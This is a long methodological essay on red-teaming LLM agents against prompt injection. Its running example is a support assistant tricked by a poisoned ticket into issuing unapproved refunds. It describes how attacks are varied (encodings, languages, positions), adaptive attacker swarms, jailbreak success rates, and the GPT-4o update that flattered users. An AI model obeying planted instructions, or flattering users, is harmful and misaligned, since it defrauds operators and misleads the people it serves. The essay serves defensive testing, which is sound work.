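One experiment measured how much a tester misses by using only known attacks. CAISI's red team and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the model being tested. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office-suite user tasks, then tried them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. Because the team held back the test tasks, the new attack can't have succeeded merely by being fitted to them. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they weren't designed for. However, CAISI doesn't say that it held back any of the attacker's goals, so the 81 per cent measures how well an attack carries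 over to new user tasks, not to new attacker goals.

In another experiment, CAISI tested repeated attempts at five injection tasks: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, passing on a two-factor login code, sending the phishing emails, and a ransom scheme in which the agent emails out the user's five largest files and deletes the originals. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each task and 80 per cent after 25 attempts.

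If every attempt had a 57 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts on the same case would almost never all fail, yet they apparently did in about a fifth of the cases. As with the five refund tickets, the average must combine cases where the attack nearly always worked with others where it hardly ever did. (A case that fails 25 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 11 per cent, by the formula for clean runs.) The results for individual tasks fit this, with some succeeding much more often than the average and others much less. The malicious script had a high success rate and serious consequences, while sending out the user's data rarely succeeded but would do great harm when it did. An operator who saw only the average would not know which of these to fix first.

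The post doesn't report margins of error or the number of cases in each average, and the model is now two years old, so neither number is a reliable estimate for a current model. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 11 and 81 per cent.

### Scoring each attack over many runs

If attacks differ this much, it makes sense to give each one its own success rate. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues proposed this in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (July 2025). They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks, ran each one 50 times against a simulated application, with a fresh seed and no chat history each time, and plotted the success rates. Most of the rates were near zero, but a smaller group of attacks worked fairly often. A single run of each attack would have given roughly the same average but would not have shown the two groups.

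Freenor and colleagues chose 384 because that many yes-or-no results give an average to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. They chose 50 repeats mainly because of cost, though they add that further repeats hardly changed the rates. Fifty repeats are enough to separate attacks that nearly always fail from those that often work, but not to rank attacks of similar strength, because an attack that succeeds 25 times in 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

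They then used the rates to improve the attack writer. They found pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates, and asked a model to identify what the better one did differently and turn that into extra instructions for the attack writer. The attacks improved more than when they chose pairs in which each attack was tried once and only one succeeded. This is reasonable evidence that single results are noisy, but the comparison favoured the repeated trials, which used 50 times as much data to choose the pairs. A fairer comparison would have used single trials of 19,200 different attacks. GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge, so the result may not hold for other models.

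An attacker faces a similar choice between sending the same payload again and trying to improve it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, treat this as a problem of dividing limited computing between the two. Automated attacks such as GCG use almost all their computing to rewrite the payload. One step of GCG uses as much computing as drawing 92 replies, and one step of another method, AutoDAN, uses as much as drawing 322. An attacker could therefore draw hundreds of replies with the computing needed for a few rewriting steps.

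Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. They saved every intermediate payload and sampled many replies to each, so they could later compare different ways of dividing the same amount of compute between rewriting and repetition without running new trials. Using less compute to rewrite payloads and more to repeat them raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total compute. For some attacks, it matched the original success rate with about a hundredth of the compute. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, a method called PAIR produced rewritten payloads that were consistently better than the first one. Much of the other attacks' success came from sampling more replies.

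Repetition also changed which model looked safer. With one reply per request, the attack succeeded after 250 steps of GCG on 20 per cent of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37 per cent of those to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, which a persistent attacker could collect, the rates were 87 per cent for Gemma and 79 per cent for Llama.

All the models in this study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Beyer and colleagues say that larger ones need checking. The refund attack would also have a different budget. An ordinary customer can't use GCG, which needs access to the model's internal numbers, and is limited by the number of tickets the shop will accept before it becomes suspicious. Resending a ticket and sending an improved one each use up one ticket, so improving the attack uses less of the budget, relative to resending, than it did in the study.

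### Building a set of variants

A tester who wants to cover improved tickets as well as resent ones needs variants, meaning recorded alterations of a payload that keep its goal. For the refund ticket, the goal is always a refund without the approval check. Variants can differ along several lines:

- **Wording.** The ticket may pose as a manager's order, a system notice, a complaint or a routine correction.
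- **Language.** The same demand can arrive in English, Spanish or Polish.
- **Encoding.** The text may be plain, use look-alike characters from another alphabet, or arrive in Base64, a scheme that writes any data as ordinary letters and digits.
- **Position.** The demand can sit at the start of the ticket, at the end, inside a quoted earlier message or in an attachment.

Four wordings, three languages, three encodings and four positions make 144 combinations, so ten trials of each would take 1,440 runs. Changing one feature at a time from a starting ticket needs only 11 variants and 110 runs, but it doesn't test changes in combination. An input filter might catch Base64 in English and plain text in Polish, yet miss Base64 in Polish. A workable compromise is to pick 40 of the 144 combinations at random, with each wording, language, encoding and position appearing about equally often. That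 takes 400 runs, and the average for each option is based on at least ten variants.

The tester needs to check that each variant still makes sense. A translation may have lost the demand for a refund, or the model may be unable to read the encoding. The tester can use AgentDojo's method here too, giving the assistant the decoded task as an ordinary request on an order with an approval on file, and separately asking it what the variant's text means. If the assistant can't read the text, its failure to obey shows nothing about whether it would resist the attack.

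The tester then divides the set into a development half, which the shop's engineers may study while they improve the defences, and a held-out half, which they never see. All versions of a wording should go in the same half, because a ticket and its Polish translation are too alike to separate. Suppose the engineers adjust the input filter until the attack's success rate on the development half drops from 30 to 2 per cent. If the rate on the held-out half drops only to 20 per cent, the filter mostly recognises particular tickets. The held-out half loses its value if the engineers see its results often enough to start adjusting the filter to them as well.

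To make the set repeatable, the tester stores the exact text of every variant, including invisible characters and line breaks, along with its family, its source payload, how it was made and a version number. Correcting a typing error creates a new version. If a model wrote the variants, the tester has to save the texts themselves, since running the same instructions again would produce different ones. Published attacks often can't substitute for these records. In a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that most researchers keep their attack code and attacker models private for fear of misuse, so almost nobody can run those attacks on a newly released model.

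The tester runs the trials in shuffled order. If all ten trials of one variant ran at noon and all ten of another at midnight, a difference in server load could look like a difference between the variants.

### One variant a hundred times, or ten variants ten times

Suppose that three in ten wordings of the refund ticket work half the time and the rest never work, so the true average success rate is 15 per cent. A tester who doesn't know this can run 100 trials on randomly chosen wordings. The correlation between trials of the same wording, ρ, is about 0.41, so the effective sample size is about 2 for one wording run 100 times, 21 for ten wordings run ten times each, and 100 for 100 wordings run once each.

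| Variants × repeats | Chance of seeing no success at all | Typical error in the average rate | Chance that a working variant fails every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 70% | 23 points | practically 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 3% | 8 points | 0.1% |
| 100 × 1 | practically 0 | 4 points | 50% |

With one variant run a hundred times, the tester will most likely pick a wording that never works, see a hundred failures and conclude that the assistant is secure. With ten variants run ten times each, the tester will almost certainly find the weakness and can identify which tickets exploit it. A hundred variants run once each give the best estimate of the average, but half of the working tickets will look harmless, and the tester can't tell a reliable attack from one that succeeded by chance. Ten variants with ten runs each are a good compromise when the tester needs both the average and a list of working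 tickets to guide repairs.

Measurements on a real model also suggest that varying an attack works better than repeating it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) planted a harmless tool call in 174 summarising tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and roughly half of single attempts succeeded. The paper estimates from these results that an attacker who resends one prompt ten times has a 93.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99.6 per cent if the attempts aren't tied to a single prompt. The two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly because single attempts succeeded so often. Changing the wording should help the attacker more on a model with more cases where repeating a prompt rarely works, such as the one CAISI tested.

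### An attacker who adapts

A real attacker is not limited to the attacks in a test set, however carefully the tester builds it. Debenedetti and colleagues raised this objection when they released AgentDojo. They argued that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, so a fixed list soon measures little except whether the defender has seen it. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks.

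*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced the main techniques of four published attacks on newer models and got no successes in 40 trials. One of those attacks, RL-Hammer, had originally reported a 98 per cent success rate against GPT-4o. With only 40 trials, the true success rate could still be up to 7 per cent, and higher for any one of the four techniques, but the old attacks are clearly much less effective than they were. Kurakin and colleagues date the change to mid-2025, when fixed payloads stopped working on the leading models of the time. That autumn, Nasr and colleagues reported that using a model to rewrite payloads in response to each defence had raised success rates against twelve published defences from nearly 0 to over 90 per cent.

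Human attackers also adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, though far more on some than others. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

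Kurakin and colleagues then built an attacker to test whether this means the problem is solved. A swarm of AI agents, divided into teams with different strategies, writes payloads and tries them on the target. After every attempt, the agent sees a score and how the target behaved. The agents share notes on a whiteboard, can look up the best payloads other agents have found, and continue until one payload gets a perfect score or the budget runs out. The targets were four versions of Gemini and several open models, in 100 simulated scenarios. The attacker's goal in each was an unrelated and usually harmless tool call, such as logging someone's vital signs during a conversation about booking a tutor. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model obeys planted instructions at all, since a model that refuses to steal a password may be recognising the harm rather than the planted instruction.

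The strongest version of the swarm succeeded against even the most robust models, and all of them became easier to attack as the attacking model became more capable. So a model with an attack success rate below 1 per cent on a fixed collection of attacks could still be seriously vulnerable to a new one.

The swarm also had advantages that a dishonest customer would lack. It saw a score after every attempt, whereas the customer would see at most the assistant's reply. The Gemini models also ran without the protections that Google normally places around them. However, harmless-looking goals resemble the refund attack more closely than stealing passwords does, because issuing refunds is the assistant's ordinary work and a refund doesn't look wrong in itself.

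The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a jailbreak technique that branches out from promising prompts and drops weak ones. It got harmful answers to about 10 to 12 per cent of the prompts that three recent Anthropic models answered. A search with more attempts or a better attacking model might have succeeded more often. A success rate for adaptive attacks is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, the feedback the attacker received and the model that wrote the attacks.

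A fixed set of attacks can't put an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and a shop that reports zero successes on one should not claim otherwise. The set can still prove that a weakness exists if one of its tickets gets an unapproved refund, however old that ticket is. It also covers attackers who copy what they find online, who may be the most common kind a small shop meets. Copying can work, since CAISI found that some families of attack from the contest succeeded across many models and scenarios. Because the inputs stay the same, a fixed set also allows a fair comparison of two configurations, whereas an adaptive search would attack each one with different payloads.

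In the same contest, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. Testers should therefore collect attacks that succeeded against robust models where possible. Payloads from an adaptive search on the shop's own assistant are better still, and the tester can add them to the set under a new version number once repeated trials confirm that they work. The tester should keep the old variants so that later results remain comparable with earlier ones, but report their success rate separately. If the shop added 60 old tickets that never work to 40 new ones that work 20 per cent of the time, the combined rate of 8 per cent would make the assistant look more than twice as secure as it is against the new tickets.

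## Comparisons before and after a revision

A stored set of variants lets the shop run the same attacks before and after a revision, meaning any change to the assistant's configuration. A test result describes only the configuration tested, so it may no longer hold after any revision. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that new model releases, edited prompts and updated documents can change an application's behaviour without any visible change to its code. A shop that retests only when its own programmers release something will therefore miss many revisions. Changes to the model, the system prompt, the retrieval step and the policy layer each affect how the assistant handles the poisoned ticket in a different way.

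### New weights and silent updates

A new model version has new weights, the numbers that determine how the model scores each token. In the two-token example, the model scored CHECK two points above REFUND, and the attack worked 12 per cent of the time at temperature 1. If a new version cuts that lead to one point, the attack's success rate rises to 27 per cent at the same temperature. This can happen without the supplier intending it, because training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere.

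An update to ChatGPT shows how testing can miss such a shift. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of the GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The results of the company's stored tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A before-and-after comparison detects only changes in what it measures. The account doesn't cover prompt injection, so it is an open question whether the more sycophantic model also followed planted instructions more often.

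OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update. It edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous model the next day. A tester who compared ChatGPT on 23 April with ChatGPT on 30 April might have found little difference, despite three revisions in between.

Suppliers also change hosted models without changing the name that customers use. In an early measurement, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared GPT-4 in March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts their finding that the share of generated programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Any program that didn't run exactly as delivered counted as a failure, so a change in formatting could lower the share as easily as worse code could.

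Some silent changes are accidents that affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how bugs lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September of that year. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so one tester might have hit the fault repeatedly while another never saw it.

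A second fault, which Anthropic found in December 2024, was that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In the refund example, that token is CHECK, and without it the software would choose REFUND. Anthropic reports worse answers but no security failures. However, a fault like this could release the money even if the model, prompt and ticket stayed the same.

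Customers can watch for unannounced changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports sending the same queries every hour and comparing the probabilities returned. It counted a change only when the difference between neighbouring periods exceeded that service's usual difference by at least 12 standard deviations. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) and seven providers. There was no independent record to check them against, though one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly.

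According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a detector of this kind can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. A threshold of 12 standard deviations strongly protects against false alarms, so it probably misses small changes. An alarm is a reason for the shop to retest, but it doesn't show whether the attack has become easier.

### A reworded system prompt

The system prompt is part of the text that the model continues, so an edit to it can affect every later score. The shop might soften "never issue a refund before the approval check" to "check approval where appropriate", or move the rule below a long passage about tone. Edits on other subjects can matter too, since an instruction to resolve tickets in fewer steps might lead the model to skip the approval check.

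In April 2026, Anthropic released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a new line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

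A single drop among many tests could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared with two models. The tests measured programming quality, not resistance to attack. The tester could apply the same method to the refund assistant by removing one instruction at a time and running the same tickets against each version.

An edit can also bypass testing. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok chatbot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI, which makes Grok, called the change unauthorised in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review each change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for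 an incident that February.

Testing before each release can't catch an edit that someone makes outside the release process. The shop can detect such an edit by storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) of the prompt it tested and comparing it with the hash of the live prompt. If the two differ, the old test result no longer applies.

### New documents and a different ranking

Changing the retrieval step changes what the model receives alongside the ticket. A new help article might contain a payload, or it might only describe cases in which staff can waive approval. A change in ranking can do harm without any new text. If the article that restates the refund rule drops from third place to sixth and the application retrieves only five articles, the model no longer receives it. The tester can confirm this from a log of the retrieved documents.

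Even harmless documents can change how a model behaves. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering with retrieved documents. With RAG, each model received the five paragraphs of English Wikipedia that best matched the question. A judge model labelled the answers safe or unsafe, and two judge models checked the documents. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four of the models.

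| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Only 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets contained an unsafe document, so most of the unsafe answers came with sets of safe documents. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, models did not follow the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from their training. Gemma's lower rate of unsafe answers with safe documents is misleading, because it also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions when given documents.

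In the main comparison, the models with retrieval received both documents and an instruction to answer from them, while the models without retrieval received neither. An and colleagues also varied the number of documents. A single document could noticeably shift a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse. This suggests that the documents themselves contribute, though it doesn't measure how much of the original difference the instruction caused.

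Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) later separated the possible causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by giving five open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random safe documents. They supplied the documents directly so that a model couldn't look safe just because a search had missed the dangerous page. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer and the fewest with random documents, so extra text alone doesn't explain the earlier result.

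With documents on the same topic, unsafe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B rose well above the level without documents and those from Phi-4 rose slightly, while three other models stayed near that level or fell below it. The finding that safe documents make models less safe therefore holds only for some models. Both experiments used plain harmful questions, and neither measured whether instructions planted in a ticket succeed more often when the help articles change. But they show that a shop can't assume its earlier results will still hold with a new index just because the new documents are harmless.

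An and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts built against models without retrieval failed once retrieval was on. An attack can stop working because it no longer fits the configuration it was built for. A tester who reran only those prompts would conclude that retrieval had made the models more secure, even though the same models gave more unsafe answers to plain questions with retrieval on.

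### Filters and permissions

A policy revision changes what reaches the model or what the model can do, but not the model itself. An input filter typically gives each text a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose the shop's filter blocks 90 per cent of attack tickets, and the model obeys 12 per cent of those that get through. The overall success rate is 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 per cent. If the filter also blocks too many genuine complaints, the shop might raise the threshold until the filter blocks only 60 per cent of attacks. With the same model, the success rate then rises to 0.40 × 0.12, or 4.8 per cent.

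Permissions determine how much damage a model can do by following instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) observes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a paper on choosing and monitoring deployed LLM systems, describes a case close to the refund example, in which an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. If the shop later gave that assistant the refund tool, its earlier record of zero unapproved refunds would not show how it behaves in the new configuration.

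Neither paper measures a policy revision, but Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a similar case. After finding that its software dropped the top token, the company added a workaround. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. A permission rule can hide a weakness in the same way. If the rule blocks every unapproved refund, the number issued stays at zero even if a new model attempts twice as many. Unless the shop also counts attempted refund calls, it will discover the weakness only when it relaxes the rule.

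### The same 200 tickets before and after

To attribute a difference in results to a revision, the tester changes only one part of the application and runs the same cases on both versions. If the revision is a new system prompt, both runs use the same model version, document index, filters, permissions, sampling settings, customer records and judge. This is a paired comparison, because each case has one result from before the revision and one from after.

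The tester should run the two versions side by side, with trials in shuffled order. If the tester compares today's run with one from last month, an unannounced update to the model could look like an effect of the new prompt. The shop should therefore keep a working copy of the old configuration until the comparison is finished. When a supplier is about to withdraw a model, the tester has to make the comparison while both versions are available.

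Suppose the shop rewrites the system prompt and the tester runs 200 attack tickets once on each version. A ticket fails if it gets an unapproved refund and passes otherwise.

| | New prompt: pass | New prompt: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt: pass** | 166 | 12 |
| **Old prompt: fail** | 4 | 18 |

Twelve tickets newly fail and four newly pass, so the attack success rate rises from 11 to 15 per cent. The exact McNemar test asks how easily chance could produce such a lopsided split. The 184 tickets with unchanged results don't help to tell which version is weaker, so the test uses only the 16 that changed. If the new prompt made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 is

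p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2^16 = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08.

A prompt with no effect would therefore produce a split this uneven about one time in 13, which is suggestive but misses the usual threshold of 0.05. An ordinary comparison of 22 failures in 200 with 30 in 200 gives a higher p-value, about 0.23, because it ignores the pairing, so the large differences between easy and hard tickets obscure the change.

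The calculation treats the tickets as independent, but results for translations of the same ticket are correlated. A permutation test can account for both this correlation and repeated trials. The tester calculates the difference between the old and new success rates for each source ticket, pooling its variants and repeats. A computer then swaps the "old" and "new" labels for a random selection of source tickets and recalculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times, with a new selection each time, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

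Whatever the p-value, the shop should look at the twelve tickets. Each has now obtained an unapproved refund, so the new configuration is vulnerable to it, but the new prompt may not be to blame. A ticket that works one time in ten on both versions can easily fail on the first run and succeed on the second. The tester can run each of the twelve another 20 times per version and leave out the original results, since they were used to choose the tickets. If a ticket then succeeds 14 times with the new prompt and never with the old one, there is a clear regression, meaning that a protection that worked before the revision no longer does.

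### The old version against itself

Some of the 16 changed verdicts would have changed without any revision. To estimate how many, the tester runs the old version a second time on the same 200 tickets and compares its two runs. Suppose seven verdicts differ. Then chance alone can change about seven verdicts in 200, and it may account for a large part of the 16. The gap between 16 and 7 is not conclusive either. If the two counts were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if the underlying rates of change were the same.

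This matters for drift statistics, which measure how much an application's behaviour has changed. Abbas and colleagues propose

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where x is a request, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for it, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. They suggest estimating it on a stored set of cases, and in the refund example it is 16/200, or 8 per cent.

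Abbas and colleagues note that a change may be an improvement, so a D above zero only identifies cases to inspect. D also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so they recommend scoring correctness separately. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test D on a real system. The formula also assumes that each version always gives the same outcome for the same request. An LLM application doesn't, so D is above zero even when the "new" version is identical to the old. Here, that baseline value is 7/200, or 3.5 per cent.

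Subtracting the floor is nearly right. Let a ticket succeed with probability p on the old version and q on the new one. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q), and an old run and a new run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves exactly

(p − q)².

The tester should therefore run the new version twice as well. Suppose nine verdicts differ between its two runs. The average floor is then eight, and the excess is 16 − 8 = 8 verdicts in 200. Eight tickets that went from never working to always working would produce that excess, and so would 32 tickets whose success rates moved by 50 percentage points.

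Because the change is squared, D barely changes when every ticket shifts by a small amount. If all 200 tickets went from a 5 per cent success rate to 15 per cent, the excess would be about two changed verdicts, even though the attack had become three times as effective. The average success rate would show this increase but misses changes that cancel out, so the tester needs both measures. If eight tickets newly failed and eight newly passed, the average would stay the same and the McNemar test would detect no change, yet an attacker might have gained eight working tickets.

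### When the trend depends on the number of attempts

The number of attempts can also change the verdict on a revision. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) tested successive versions of models from seven families on the security of the code they write. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, or 380,800 programs in all. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

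The study tracks the gap between how often a model writes working code and how often it writes code that is both working and secure. With one attempt, the gap is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With 50 attempts, it is the share of tasks for which the model produces at least one working program but none that is also secure. The table gives the change in the gap, in percentage points, relative to the first version tested. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

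| Family and versions | One attempt | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 to K2.7 Code | −3.7 | no significant change |
| Qwen, Qwen 3 to Qwen 3 Coder | +0.5 (not significant) | +7.4 |
| Z.ai, GLM 4.5 to 4.7 | −1.4 (not significant) | +4.2 |

With 50 attempts, Qwen's second version was clearly less secure than its first, although the two look about equal in the first column. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the second version could no longer produce secure code at all on some tasks, while its single attempts stayed about as secure on average.

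More attempts help the programmer in this study, who needs only one secure program, but in an attack they help the attacker. Two versions of the refund assistant can have the same single-trial rate but very different any-of-k rates. Suppose every ticket works 5 per cent of the time with the old prompt, while with the new one 5 per cent of tickets always work and the rest never do. Both prompts have a single-trial rate of 5 per cent. An attacker who picks one ticket at random and sends it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success against the old prompt and a 5 per cent chance against the new one.

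The comparison is paired because every version had the same tasks, and the statistical analysis accounts for this. However, the results for the first Google and OpenAI models came from an earlier study, and the newer models had a much larger token allowance because they reason before answering. The differences for those two families therefore reflect how people use each model as well as its weights.

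Some newer models also had regressions that were not visible in their improved averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more secure code overall than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it had the highest rate of integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit, of any of the newest models. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been almost zero. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also did worse than older models on one task that tested whether an attacker could exhaust a computer's resources. The older models used a plain text search, but the newer ones treated the caller's search text as a pattern, so an attacker could supply one that takes very long to match. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun security checks after every change of model.

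### Two revisions in one release

Real releases often change several parts together, and the combined effect can differ from the sum of the separate ones. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose the shop relaxes its filter, as described above, in the same week that it adopts a new model that obeys 30 per cent of attack tickets instead of 12. If the filter is equally likely to block the tickets that either model would obey, the attack success rates are:

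| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter** | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| **New filter** | 4.8% | 12.0% |

The new filter alone raises the attack's success rate by 3.6 percentage points, and the new model alone raises it by 1.8. Together they raise it by 10.8 points, double the 5.4 expected from adding the separate increases. If the filter team and the model team each tested only their own revision against the old configuration, both might approve a release that made the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

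OpenAI suspects that something similar happened when it updated GPT-4o. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Overlapping revisions also make problems harder to diagnose. The Claude Code prompt change was one of three that Anthropic made between early March and mid-April 2026. Another reduced the model's default reasoning effort, and the third had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so Anthropic's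 staff failed to reproduce it at first.

Testing every combination of two revisions takes four configurations, and four revisions take 16. To run fewer tests, the tester can compare only the complete old and new configurations, since the shop is choosing between those two. If the new one does worse, the tester can restore one old part at a time to find the cause. This comparison can miss an effect that another revision hides, such as when a strict new permission rule masks a weaker model, so the tester should again count attempted refund calls.

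### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A p-value above 0.05 means that chance could plausibly explain the observed difference, not that the versions are equally secure. A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference. If the new prompt had let five more tickets succeed and blocked none that succeeded before, the McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, and a report could truthfully state that there was "no significant difference".

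The tester should therefore decide, before running any trials, how large an increase in the success rate the shop could tolerate. The revision passes only if the data rule out a larger increase. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the shop could tolerate an increase of 2 percentage points. In the example with 200 tickets, the success rate rose by 4 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true increase runs from roughly zero to 8. The revision fails because the interval includes increases well above 2 points, even though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

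A tester usually needs more cases to show that a revision stays within the margin than to notice a large deterioration. If 3.5 per cent of verdicts change by chance and the revision has no effect, the tester needs about 920 independent tickets for a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a 2-point increase. Running each ticket several times on both versions averages out some of the chance variation, so the tester needs fewer tickets.

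The tester should set the margin, meaning the largest acceptable increase in the attack success rate, before running the comparison. A shop that has already paid for a new prompt will be tempted to accept whatever increase it finds. The tester should also keep the original baseline. With a margin of 2 points, ten successive revisions could each raise the success rate by 1.9 points and pass a comparison with the previous version, even though the total increase was 19 points. Comparing each revision with the configuration the shop originally approved as well would reveal the accumulated increase.

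A serious new failure is unacceptable even if the average stays within the margin. If one ticket now empties the refund account every time, the average over 920 tickets rises by only about 0.1 points. The shop can catch this with a separate rule, such as blocking the release if any ticket that never worked before succeeds in repeated trials.

### A suite that runs after every revision

Software developers use regression tests, stored cases that they rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. Chishti and colleagues apply the idea to hosted models, which suppliers may change without notice. In their plan, the application's operator first writes down how the model must behave, with measurable thresholds. The operator then groups test cases by the kind of harm they check for and runs each case several times. A release check compares each group's results with its threshold and holds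 the update for review if any group falls short. Separate groups matter because an overall score can rise while one dangerous kind of failure becomes more common.

The comparison covered seven Claude models and used 25 prompts on login functions, data validation and structured output, each run three to five times. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable between versions, while tasks requiring a strict data format varied more. For example, some versions changed the type of error they raised, and one wrote its answer in the wrong programming language.

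One database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign that the supplier silently changed the model, but chance could also explain it. If a fifth of the model's attempts failed that test on both days, there would be about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures in five runs on the first day and at least one in five on the next. Comparing two sets of runs from the same version on the first day would have shown how much the results normally varied. They ran the prompts by hand through a web interface that didn't show the exact version, so they couldn't rule out either explanation. They present the work as exploratory, and acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that operators still need a statistical basis for choosing them.

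One of their example thresholds allows no security violations. That is a sensible rule for blocking a release, but passing it shows only that the failure rate is probably below the upper bound for the number of clean trials run.

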